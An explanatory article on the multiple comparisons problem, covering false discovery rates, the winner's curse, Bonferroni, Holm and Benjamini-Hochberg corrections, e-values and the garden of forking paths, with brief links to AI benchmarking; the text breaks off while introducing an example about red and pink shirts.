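# Multiple comparisons, forking paths and failures produced by search, in science and in AI

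## Why testing many hypotheses produces false findings

In statistics, the multiple comparisons problem arises when someone tests many hypotheses and pays attention to the ones that pass. Every test has some chance of passing a false hypothesis, so a long enough run of tests will almost certainly produce a result that looks real but is not. Statisticians such as John Tukey and Henry Scheffé worked on the problem in the 1950s, before computers made it routine to run thousands of tests in fields such as genetics and brain imaging. A version of the problem arises in artificial intelligence (AI) because developers try many variants of a system and keep those that do well on a test.

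### A single test

Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, works through the simplest kind of drug trial. A researcher randomly assigns people to a treatment or a placebo and compares the two groups' average responses. The null hypothesis is that the drug has no effect, meaning that the true difference between treatment and placebo is zero, and the researcher uses a test to try to reject it. Because people vary, the two averages will differ a little even if the drug is inert. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. The researcher declares a finding when the p-value is at or below a cut-off called the significance level (α), usually 0.05.

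A p-value is calculated by assuming that the drug is useless, so it can't measure how likely that is. A p-value of 0.03 therefore does not mean that there is a 3% chance that the drug is useless.

Colquhoun simulated 100,000 trials of an inert drug, with 16 people in each group. The p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% of the trials produced a "significant" result, all of them false. When he gave the drug a real effect of one standard deviation of the individual responses, 78% of the trials detected it. That percentage is the test's power, its probability of detecting a real effect. Power depends heavily on sample size. It fell to 46% with eight people per group and to 22% with four.

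### Many tests

Now suppose that a researcher tests $m$ inert drugs, each in its own independent trial. Each test has a probability of $1-\alpha$ of correctly finding nothing. The probability that all $m$ of them correctly find nothing is $(1-\alpha)^m$, which leaves

$$P(\text{at least one false finding}) = 1-(1-\alpha)^m.$$

At α = 0.05 this climbs quickly:

| Tests of true null hypotheses | Chance of at least one false finding | Expected number of false findings |
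|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |

The middle column shows the family-wise error rate, where the "family" is the set of tests considered together. The standard corrections limit this rate by requiring stronger evidence from each test.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Twenty questionnaire items that all measure nearly the same symptom tend to produce false findings together, so the chance of at least one is lower than 64% (it would be 5% if the items were perfect copies). The expected number of false findings is still $m\alpha$, so when overlapping tests do produce false findings, they produce more of them on average.

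Both effects probably contributed to the result of the best-known demonstration of the problem, a brain scan of a dead salmon. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and tracks a signal related to blood oxygen in each. The analyst typically runs a separate test on every voxel. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. Their threshold was p < 0.001, fifty times stricter than the usual one, and they ignored any group of fewer than three voxels. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels appeared active, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the fish's brain cavity.

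In a search of that size, about eight voxels would be expected to have p-values below 0.001 by chance alone. Finding sixteen is not very surprising, because neighbouring voxels share noise and the standard processing also blurs the image, so false positives occur in clumps. The team also did not adjust for noise that persists from one scan to the next, which may have made the p-values somewhat too small. When they repeated the analysis with corrections for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant, even after they raised the tolerated error rate from 5% to 25%.

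The salmon is a useful example because everyone knows the null hypothesis is true. In a living subject, the same cluster would have looked like a real result, and readers could not easily have told that it was false. A typical fMRI volume has about 130,000 voxels, so testing each one at p < 0.001 would produce about 130 false positives if none had a real effect. Yet in their full 2010 paper, Bennett and colleagues found corrections for multiple comparisons in only 193 of the 260 relevant articles that *NeuroImage* published in 2008. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had used them.

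### What share of findings is false

The chance of at least one false finding is of little use for judging how far to trust any particular finding. We need to know how many of the tested hypotheses were true to judge that.

Colquhoun's example has 1,000 hypotheses, say 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 work. Tests with 80% power detect 80 of these. Of the 900 drugs that do not work, 45 (5%) pass anyway. So 45 of the 125 findings, or 36%, are false. This is higher than the 5% many people would guess because the 5% rate applies to the 900 drugs that do not work, not to the 125 that pass.

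This share does not depend on how many hypotheses the researcher tests, as long as the mix stays the same:

| Hypotheses tested, 10% of them true | Expected true findings | Expected false findings | False share of expected findings | Chance of at least one false finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 36% | 37% |
| 100 | 8 | 4.5 | 36% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 45 | 36% | practically 100% |

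Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the general version. Let $R$ be the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested, and write the power as $1-\beta$. The share of findings that are true is

$$\frac{(1-\beta)R}{(1-\beta)R+\alpha},$$

and the number of hypotheses appears nowhere in it. With $R = 100/900$ the formula returns the 64% of the example.

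Testing more hypotheses can still raise the share of findings that are false. People who test more hypotheses are usually less selective about them, which lowers $R$. Ioannidis imagines a study of 100,000 gene variants, of which ten really affect the risk of schizophrenia. At 60% power and α = 0.05, the study would find six of the ten, along with about 5,000 variants that have no effect. Testing the *same* hypothesis repeatedly can also raise the false share. Suppose ten independent teams test each of Colquhoun's 1,000 drugs, and a drug counts as a finding if any team gets a significant result. Practically all of the 100 working drugs pass, but so do about 40% of the inert ones, since $1-0.95^{10}$ is 0.40. That makes roughly 360 false findings against 100 true ones, and the false share rises from 36% to 78%.

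The 36% figure assumes that one hypothesis in ten is true. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015) objected to this assumption in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, pointing out that if scientists are right in 55% of their guesses, only 5% of findings are false at the same power. The actual base rate is hard to measure. Jager and Leek tried to estimate the false share directly from 5,322 p-values in the abstracts of medical journals and arrived at 14%, according to *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, which also notes limitations in their method. At 80% power, 14% would mean that a bit over a quarter of the tested hypotheses are true. Low power raises the false share. Colquhoun calculates that if one hypothesis in ten is true and power is only 20%, about 70% of findings are false. The 36% is therefore best read as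 an illustration of the arithmetic. Getting the false share down to the 5% that people tend to assume requires either good guesses or a much stricter threshold.

Correcting for the number of tests does not solve this second problem on its own. Colquhoun noted in his *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra* (2015) that such a correction does not change the p-value of a single experiment, however implausible the hypothesis.

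### The winner's curse

Searches also distort estimates of how large an effect is. The best of many noisy scores tends to overestimate what it measures, a bias called the winner's curse.

Take $m$ candidates that are all equally good, with a true value of zero, and measure each one with independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. No single measurement is biased. The probability that all $m$ scores fall below some value $x$ is $\Phi(x)^m$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that one of them does. Differentiating gives the probability density of the highest score, and its average is

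$$E[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, m\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

with $\varphi$ the bell curve itself. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler studied this effect in business decisions, where a firm compares estimates of the value of several projects and picks the highest. The expected overstatement is 0.56 standard deviations for two equally good options and 1.54 for ten, as Smith and Winkler calculated. An approximation by Chen and Tyler (1999) extends the series to about 2.5 for 100 options and 3.2 for 1,000. Growth is slow, since the expected maximum can't exceed $\sqrt{2\ln m}$, but it does not stop. If someone had tested just one candidate and it had scored 3.2, the p-value (counting only high scores as extreme) would be about 0.0007. As the best of 1,000 worthless candidates, 3.2 is what one should expect.

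This can happen even when the candidates aren't equally good. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The highest-scoring candidate has a score at least as high as the truly best candidate's and a true value no higher, so its score overshoots its true value by at least as much as the best candidate's score does. The best candidate's overshoot is zero on average, because which candidate is best doesn't depend on the noise. The highest-scoring candidate's average overshoot is therefore zero or more.

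Choosing the candidate with the highest estimate tends to select one whose estimate is too high. This bias is small if one candidate is far better than the rest, because that candidate nearly always wins. Shared errors also reduce the bias. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low, by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser picks it. If the errors always move together, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the choice introduces no bias.

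A significance threshold, like a contest, favors results inflated by luck, so even a true finding can overstate the size of an effect. In Colquhoun's simulations, the true difference between drug and placebo was 1.0, but the average measured difference among trials that reached significance was 1.14 at 78% power, about 1.4 at 46% and about 1.8, almost double the true value, at 22%. With four people per group, a measured difference has to be around 1.7 or more to count as significant, so a trial of a drug with a real effect of 1.0 reaches significance only when chance inflates the measured difference.

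Measuring the winner again, on fresh data, removes the bias, since nobody picked it for its second score.

### Three ingredients

A false cluster in a dead fish and an overrated drug result from the same kind of process. Someone tries many candidates, applies a test that sometimes passes the wrong ones, and keeps the ones that pass. A failure is search-driven if this process makes it likely overall even though it is rare on any one try.

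The problem mostly disappears if any one of its three causes is removed: many tests, a chance of error in each, and selection among the results. A researcher who tests one inert drug at α = 0.05 gets a false positive only 5% of the time, and a test with no false positives could be run a million times without producing a false finding. Selection is easier to overlook. If a researcher tests 20 inert drugs and publishes all 20 results, one of them significant, readers can see that this is what chance predicts. If the researcher published only the significant result, it would look like a discovery. Selection can also occur when a researcher runs only one test but chooses the analysis after seeing the data.

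AI developers generate many candidates, such as model versions, prompts or attempted attacks, and keep whichever score best. The benchmarks and automated graders they use for scoring sometimes pass the wrong ones. Attempts to explain what happens inside a model can go wrong in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports plausible-looking explanations of neural networks whose weights were random. It argues that when several explanations fit the data equally well, the chance of finding a spurious one rises as the space of possible explanations grows.

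## Controlling the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate

Suppose a researcher runs ten tests and gets these p-values: 0.001, 0.0053, 0.012, 0.018, 0.024, 0.040, 0.09, 0.21, 0.45 and 0.74. Six are below 0.05, so without correction she has six findings. The three most common corrections leave her with one, two and five. The counts differ so much mainly because the corrections limit different kinds of error.

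### Two error rates

Let $K$ be the number of tests in the family and $m$ the number whose null hypothesis is true, which nobody knows in practice. The researcher declares $D$ findings, of which $F$ are false. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false finding:

$$\text{FWER} = P(F \ge 1).$$

The false discovery rate (FDR), which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced in 1995, is the expected share of false findings among all declared findings:

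$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{F}{D}\right],$$

where $F/D$ counts as zero if there are no findings. A procedure controls one of these rates at 5% if the rate stays at or below 5% whichever of the null hypotheses happen to be true.

If all the null hypotheses are true, every finding is false, and the family-wise error rate (FWER) equals the false discovery rate (FDR). Otherwise the FDR is usually lower. One false finding in a list of 20 counts as a full failure in the FWER, but the FDR averages the proportion of findings that are false, which is only 5% for this list.

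Controlling the FWER suits decisions in which a single false finding does damage. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, gives the example of a treatment that could win approval on any one of five outcomes. If the treatment does nothing and the outcomes are roughly independent, uncorrected tests would give it a 23% chance of approval. Controlling the FDR suits screening. A geneticist who picks 200 genes for follow-up experiments can tolerate ten false leads, and would lose far more by insisting on a list with no mistakes. But the FDR is an average over the list and a poor guide to any particular entry, since the weakest finding is more likely to be false than the strongest.

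### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level $\alpha$ by the number of tests $K$ and counts a result as significant only if its p-value is at or below $\alpha/K$. With ten tests and $\alpha = 0.05$, the cut-off is 0.005, and only the result with a p-value of 0.001 is significant.

Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, give a short proof that this controls the FWER. Each of the $m$ true null hypotheses has a probability of at most $\alpha/K$ of producing a false finding. The probability of at least one false finding can't exceed the sum of these probabilities, which is at most $m\alpha/K \leq \alpha$.

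This argument works for any dependence between the tests. With ten independent tests of true null hypotheses, the actual error rate is $1-0.995^{10}$, or 4.9%, which is close to the 5% allowed. When tests overlap heavily, the correction is stricter than it needs to be. The minP method avoids this by estimating how small the smallest p-value tends to be when there is no effect, given the overlap in the actual data. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* reports a simulation of 48 overlapping ways to analyse one medical question, with no real association in the data. At least one analysis was significant in 70% to 76% of the data sets, compared with the 91% expected if the analyses had been independent. The minP method held this rate at 5%, while Bonferroni pushed it below 5%, which reduces power.

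Sture Holm published an improvement on Bonferroni in 1979. It goes through the p-values in order:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $\alpha/K$. If it is larger than that, stop and declare nothing.
3. If it passes, declare it a finding and compare the next with $\alpha/(K-1)$, the one after with $\alpha/(K-2)$, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that fails. It and all the larger ones are not findings.

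The cut-off can loosen in this way because only true null hypotheses can produce false findings. Until the procedure makes its first mistake, everything it declares is a real effect. All $m$ true null hypotheses are therefore still being tested when that mistake occurs, and the cut-off is at most $\alpha/m$. A first mistake thus requires at least one of these $m$ hypotheses to have a p-value at or below $\alpha/m$. By the same addition as before, the probability of that is at most $\alpha$.

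Holm's procedure rejects every null hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects, and sometimes more, with the same guarantee on the family-wise error rate and no further assumptions. The main reason to prefer Bonferroni is that it is simpler.

### Benjamini-Hochberg

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) controls the FDR:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and write $p_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le k\alpha/K$.
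3. Declare the $k$ smallest p-values findings.

In the example, if the researcher sets her cut-off at 0.024, she should expect at most 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 false findings. That cut-off gives her five findings, so the estimated share of false ones is 0.24/5, or 4.8%. Raising the cut-off to 0.040 adds a sixth finding, but the estimate rises to 0.40/6, or 6.7%. BH picks the highest cut-off at which the estimate is at most 5%.

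| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | BH cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
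| 9 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| **Findings** | 6 uncorrected | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Holm's procedure starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first one that exceeds its cut-off. BH finds the largest p-value that meets its cut-off and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as findings. If the third p-value had been 0.016, it would have exceeded its BH cut-off of 0.015 but still counted as a finding, because the fifth p-value passes.

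BH keeps the FDR at or below $\alpha$ under the assumption that the tests are independent or positively dependent in a technical sense. Roughly, positive dependence means that a small p-value for a true null hypothesis does not make the other p-values tend to be larger. One-sided tests on positively correlated, normally distributed measurements meet this condition. Tests of whether drug A beats drug B and whether drug B beats drug C may not, because if B does poorly by chance, the first p-value tends to be smaller and the second larger.

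Without any assumption about how the tests depend on each other, the FDR for $K$ tests can be higher by a factor of up to $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$ (recounted in Wang and Ramdas, 2020, *False discovery rate control with e-values*). This is about 2.9 for ten tests and 7.5 for a thousand. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli's version of the procedure divides $\alpha$ by this factor, which controls the FDR under any dependence. In the example it leaves one finding, as Bonferroni does.

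### The price in power

In Colquhoun's example of 1,000 candidate drugs, 100 work and each test has 80% power at a cut-off of 0.05, so we can calculate how many real effects a correction misses. We can't do this for the ten p-values because we don't know which of the six uncorrected findings are real. The figures below assume that the test statistic follows a normal distribution.

| Rule | Approximate cut-off | Working drugs found, of 100 | Inert drugs that pass, of 900 |
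|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 80 | 45 |
| BH at 5% | 0.002 | 39 | 1.8 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 0.00005 | 10 | 0.05 |

BH removes nearly all of the false findings but also about half of the true ones. Bonferroni misses 90 of the 100 working drugs. Holm would do hardly any better, because ten rejections only lower its divisor from 1,000 to 990.

Larger samples can restore the lost power. Returning to 80% power would take about 75% more patients per trial under BH and about three times as many under Bonferroni. Frane thinks this is the proper remedy for missed effects, and that a researcher who can't enlarge the sample should hold off on claims until a bigger study confirms them. That is reasonable for drug trials but less helpful to someone studying a rare disease whose sample already includes every patient who has it.

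### Looking repeatedly at growing data

Researchers can also test a single hypothesis many times by checking the results as the data come in. Pawitan and Sjölander describe a scientist who brings a statistician 100 observations, with a result 2.1 standard errors from zero (p = 0.036). But the scientist had planned to collect another 100 observations if the first 100 weren't significant, so there were two opportunities for a false positive. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the threshold for each test has to be 2.18 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. The result is therefore not significant, even though the scientist never collected the second batch.

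If the scientist had used 1.96 both times, the error rate would have been about 8%. This is a little below the 9.75% for two independent tests, because the second look includes the data from the first. With five equally spaced looks, the rate rises to about 14%, and with ten to about 19%. Someone who kept collecting data and testing it forever would be certain to get a significant result eventually. Trial statisticians deal with this by fixing the number of looks beforehand and using a stricter cut-off at each.

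E-values let researchers look at the data at any time, without a schedule. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against the null hypothesis, and its expected value is at most 1 if that hypothesis is true. It is easiest to think of one as the result of a bet. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair. A sceptic starts with \$1 and bets on heads before every flip, so that heads multiplies her money by 1.2 and tails multiplies it by 0.8. If the coin is fair, her money stays at \$1 on average. If it lands heads 60% of the time, she will reach \$20 after roughly 150 flips.

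An experimenter betting against the null hypothesis may stop whenever she likes. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair, and no stopping rule can raise her average above the \$1 she started with. If she planned to stop at \$20 and reached it more than one time in 20, her average would be above \$1. Her money is the e-value, so rejecting the null hypothesis when the e-value reaches $1/\alpha$ has an error rate of at most $\alpha$, however often she looks. Later experimenters can continue from where she stopped by multiplying her e-value by their own, provided that theirs is a fair bet given what came before.

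Wang and Ramdas adapted BH to e-values. To apply their procedure, called e-BH, sort the $K$ e-values from largest to smallest, write $e_{[k]}$ for the $k$-th, and reject the $k$ hypotheses with the largest e-values, for the largest $k$ that satisfies

$$\frac{k\,e_{[k]}}{K} \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

With ten hypotheses and α = 0.05, the left side has to reach 20. If the three largest e-values are 90, 80 and 70 and the rest are below 10, the left side is 9 for $k=1$, 16 for $k=2$ and 21 for $k=3$. The researcher therefore rejects those three hypotheses, although an e-value of 90 alone would not have been enough.

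The procedure controls the FDR under any dependence. To see why, suppose there are $D$ findings, each with an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha D)$. Each false finding contributes $1/D$ to the false share, which is at most $\alpha/K$ times its e-value. The e-value of each true null hypothesis averages at most 1, so summing over all $m$ of them and taking the average gives an FDR of at most $m\alpha/K$. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages however the terms depend on each other, so the proof doesn't require independence. By the same argument, a researcher can drop hypotheses after seeing their e-values, as long as $K$ still counts all the ones she started with.

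E-BH also loses power. Wang and Ramdas give a formula that turns any p-value into an e-value, $p^{-1/2}-1$. Applied to the ten p-values above, it gives 30.6 for the smallest and 5.5 for the fifth, and e-BH then finds nothing. They warn that e-BH will typically be no more powerful than BH when the e-values come from p-values in this way. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that even with better e-values, the procedure often has an FDR far below its target and so misses real effects. E-values make most sense when the data arrive in a stream, when the tests depend on each other in unknown ways, or when nobody knows how to compute a valid p-value. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses e-BH for claims about how AI models behave.

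### Thresholds for whole fields

Two fields don't leave the correction to each researcher and instead use one very strict threshold for everyone.

In genetics this followed a bad experience. From the 1980s to the early 2000s, researchers tested individual genes that they suspected of contributing to a disease, and other teams could replicate few of the results, as Pawitan and Sjölander recount. Genome-wide association studies then began to test around a million variants at once. At 0.05, a million variants with no effect would produce 50,000 false findings per study. The field settled on the Bonferroni cut-off for a million tests:

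$$\frac{0.05}{1{,}000{,}000} = 5\times10^{-8}.$$

Achieving 80% power at a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which corrects 0.05 for a million tests, takes only about five times as many people as at 0.05. The increase is this small because the tails of the normal distribution fall off so quickly.

Particle physicists claim a discovery only when a signal is at least five standard deviations ("five sigma") above what known physics predicts. The probability of such an excess by chance is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 3.5 million. The threshold is a convention and isn't calculated from the number of tests. It is strict partly to allow for errors in the physicists' model of their detector. It also allows for a very broad search, since about 170,000 independent tests at five sigma would have a 5% chance of producing at least one false positive.

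Physicists call the multiple comparisons problem the look-elsewhere effect. When they search for a new particle of unknown mass, they look for a bump in the data anywhere along a range of masses. If there is no particle, a bump of at least three sigma has a probability of 0.00135 at any one place, but the probability of seeing one somewhere among 100 independent places is $1-(1-0.00135)^{100}$, about 13%. Physicists therefore report a "local" significance, for the place where the bump appeared, and a "global" one, for the whole search. A five-sigma local result in the same search is still about four sigma globally. In 2015, the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider saw an excess of photon pairs at around 750 GeV. It was between three and four sigma locally but only about two globally, and it disappeared when more data came in the next year.

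Both thresholds account for only part of the search. Pawitan and Sjölander point out that geneticists apply the 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold separately to each trait, however many traits they study. A team that examines 100 traits runs 100 million tests but corrects for only one million.

### What counts as a family

This inconsistency is hard to avoid, because every correction requires someone to decide which tests belong together, and the mathematics doesn't settle that. The decision can affect the results more than the choice of procedure does. Suppose the researcher with ten p-values adds ten effects that everyone already knows to be real, with p-values near zero. The family now has 20 members, the BH cut-off for the sixteenth is 16 × 0.05/20 = 0.040, and all six of her original results with p-values up to 0.040 become findings. If she adds ten hopeless hypotheses instead, only one of the six is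 a finding. With Holm's procedure, adding the known effects doesn't increase the number of findings among the original ten, which stays at two, but adding the hopeless hypotheses still reduces it.

*Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) describes how biologists follow custom in choosing which comparisons to correct for. In an experiment with several doses and genotypes, they often correct for the comparisons between doses. If the same experiment measures 20,000 genes, they usually correct across all the genes for one comparison and ignore the other comparisons.

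Pawitan and Sjölander give a harder example, a cancer drug study that measured ten patient characteristics. The best p-value was 0.007, for the Karnofsky index, a measure of how well patients can function. The Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.07, which is not significant. If the researchers had named the index as their main interest beforehand, it would have needed no correction. A second team that studies only the Karnofsky index could then ask for that variable alone, and apparently claim a significant result from the same data in which the first team found none. But if the first team had approached the second, it could have picked a team to suit its best result, so a correction would seem necessary after all.

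The tests in a single investigation are a sensible default family to correct for, because readers usually want to judge one investigation. Critics of correction sometimes conclude that families are arbitrary, and ask why a researcher shouldn't correct for every test in her career. Frane replies that the choice is "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", much like the choice of a sample size.

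Boulesteix and Hoffmann (2024), in *To adjust or not to adjust*, offer a more useful rule. Researchers should correct across a set of tests only if they use significance to decide which of those tests to report, emphasise or build conclusions on. A trial that counts as a success if any of three main outcomes is significant needs a correction for three tests, while a table that gives 30 results equal weight needs no correction. This fits the earlier point that multiple tests do little harm without selection among the results. It also resolves most of the Karnofsky puzzle, because the answer depends on whether anyone picked the index for its p-value. Boulesteix and Hoffmann concede that researchers who have seen the results can easily persuade themselves that they had always meant to report just those ones.

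Pawitan and Sjölander describe a method by Jelle Goeman and Aldo Solari that gives a lower limit on the number of real effects in any group of results, even if the researcher chose the group after seeing the results. In the cancer study, it gives 95% confidence that at least one of the top three differences is real. That is enough to justify another study, though the method does not identify which of the three are real.

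### Whether to correct at all

In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, the epidemiologist Rothman (1990) rejected routine correction. He observed that each test of a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of a false positive, "whether one or one billion are examined", and that correcting for the other tests means missing more real effects. He also thought that correction rests on a "universal null hypothesis", in which chance is the default explanation for everything in the data. He believed scientists should assume that nature follows regular laws and should not penalise themselves for exploring leads that may turn out to be wrong.

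Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, added that correction makes the meaning of a result depend on how many other tests were run. He also argued that Bonferroni only addresses whether all the null hypotheses are true at once, which researchers rarely care about. He recommended simply describing which tests were done and why.

Frane explains that Bonferroni controls the FWER even if only some of the null hypotheses are true, so the point about the universal null hypothesis is mistaken. A researcher can say which results passed the corrected threshold. Without a correction, two true null hypotheses are enough to nearly double the error rate.

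Rothman's remark about one or one billion tests is correct, and it agrees with the earlier result that the false share doesn't depend on the number of tests. It does depend on how many of the hypotheses are true.­

If half of all tested hypotheses are true and tests have 80% power, about 6% of the significant results will be false without correction, and Rothman's policy of not correcting does little harm. If only one in ten is true, 36% will be false. Rothman later wrote that correction may suit experiments on psychic phenomena but is harder to defend for the effects of drugs, where real associations are to be expected. Frane replies that the correction is arithmetic and has nothing to do with how sceptical one is of the subject. That is true of the error rate, but whether the correction is worth the loss of power depends on how many real effects there are to miss. The candidate-gene studies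 suggest that researchers can badly overestimate this number.

Perneger's advice to describe the tests works if the description is complete and the conclusions don't depend on the significant results. Boulesteix and Hoffmann would not require a correction under those conditions either.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009; journal version 2012), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, object to correction for a different reason. They argue that hardly any effect in social science is exactly zero, so the errors that matter are getting an effect's sign wrong or badly misjudging its size, not rejecting a true null hypothesis. Bonferroni correction widens the interval around each estimate without changing the estimate. They would instead change the estimates themselves, using a multilevel model that treats the effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates its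 spread from the data.

Suppose several schools try the same coaching programme. Let $\sigma_y$ be the standard error of each school's estimate and $\sigma_\theta$ the spread of the true effects. The model pulls every estimate towards the overall average, and the difference between two schools shrinks by the factor $\sigma_\theta^2/(\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_y^2)$. The uncertainty shrinks too, but by less, so the ratio of the difference to its uncertainty falls by

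$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_y^2/\sigma_\theta^2}}.$$

If the noise is twice as large as the true spread, this factor is 0.45, and a raw difference has to be about 4.4 standard errors to count as significant. If the true spread is much larger than the noise, the factor is close to 1 and the model changes almost nothing. The size of the correction depends on how large the noise is relative to the true spread, and the number of comparisons doesn't enter the formula.

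Gelman and colleagues tested this in simulations modelled on a real study of coaching for the SAT, an American college admissions test, in eight schools, which gives 28 pairs of schools to compare. With small true differences, the ordinary analysis found at least one significant difference in 47% of 1,000 simulations, and only 63% of its significant differences had the right sign. The multilevel model found at least one in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign. With true differences twice as large, the signs were right 86% of the time for the ordinary analysis and 96% for the multilevel model. In both cases the multilevel model found far fewer significant differences, so it was again more reliable but missed most of the real differences.

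In other data, the multilevel model is less conservative than the classical corrections. Gelman and colleagues reanalysed data from a programme for premature babies at eight sites, split by birth weight. Four of the Bonferroni intervals included zero, while none of the multilevel intervals came close to it, because the model used data from all the sites to estimate the effect at each one.

The approach assumes that the effects are similar enough in kind to share a distribution. That is plausible for one programme at eight sites, but much less so for 120 combinations of outcome, treatment, sex and ethnic group, a case that Gelman and colleagues leave to further research. They also accept that classical corrections can be reasonable where effects are close to zero, as in genetics or in a study claiming that attractive parents have more daughters. The main condition, which Gelman stated in a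 blog post, *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), is that the real effects follow the distribution that the analysis assumes. If they do, the results are reliable on average; if they don't, the results can go wrong.

Shrinkage requires the other comparisons to be in the model, just as Bonferroni requires a count of them. If a researcher chose her test after looking at the data, there may be no definite number of tests. Frane warns that correcting only for the tests she formally ran would then give a false sense of security.

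## Forking paths: a multiple-comparisons problem with only one test

A researcher who runs only one test can produce false positives as often as if she had run several, if the data influence how she analyses them. An analysis involves many decisions, such as which participants to exclude, which groups to compare and which variables to control for. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called these choices "researcher degrees of freedom". Corrections for multiple testing require a count of the tests, and counting only the test she ran can understate the risk of a false positive.

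Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explained how researchers who run only one test, and have no intention of cheating, can still have a multiple-comparisons problem. The forking paths are the analyses they would have carried out if their data had looked different.

### One test that depends on the data

Gelman and Loken distinguish four procedures. In their notation, $y$ is the data, $T$ is the test statistic and $\phi$ stands for all the choices that go into the analysis.

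1. The researcher has a single fixed test, $T(y)$.
2. She could use any of several tests but picks one before she sees the data, $T(y;\phi)$.
3. She runs one test, but would have run a different one on different data, $T(y;\phi(y))$.
4. She goes fishing, which means that she runs many tests and reports the best, $T(y;\phi_{\text{best}}(y))$.

A p-value is valid if the test is fixed or the researcher picked it before seeing the data. Fishing, or p-hacking, inflates the error rate as any search does. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers neither settle on a test in advance nor fish, and instead run one test whose form depends on the data. When critics raise multiple comparisons, these researchers hear an accusation of fishing and reply that they ran only one test. That is true, but it doesn't show that they would have run the same test if the data had been different.

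Suppose that a drug does nothing, and that an analyst has equal numbers of men and women in her trial. She looks at the difference between drug and placebo in each sex, sees that it is larger among the men, and tests only the men. Her result is significant whenever the larger of the two differences is big enough, which is to say whenever at least one of the two groups would have passed. The probability of that is

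$$1-0.95^2 = 9.75\%.$$

Her error rate was exactly the same as if she had tested both groups and reported the smaller p-value, because comparing the two averages let her pick the group that would give it. Her software calculated the p-value as if she would have tested the men regardless of the data, but with other data she would have tested the women.

More options raise the false-positive rate further. Suppose she would also have considered testing the whole sample, or testing whether the drug affects men and women differently, and would have run whichever of the four tests looked strongest. Her false-positive rate would then be about 13%. Four independent tests would give a higher rate, 18.5%, because they wouldn't share data as these four do.

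The choice affects the error rate only if it is related to the result. If the analyst had tossed a coin to decide whether to test men or women, her error rate would have stayed at 5%.

In real research, a theory usually provides a good reason for the choice, so researchers rarely just pick the bigger number. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats do better on a maths problem about health care and Republicans on one about the military. The researcher can explain an effect that appears only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one that appears only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. One scientific hypothesis is compatible with many statistical ones, and she can sincerely believe that her theory implied the one she tested.

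### Red and pink shirts

In 2013 the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink than women at other points in their menstrual cycle. They surveyed 100 adults online and 24 college students, and the result was significant in both samples. Gelman and Loken use the study to show how many other analyses would have fitted the same theory.

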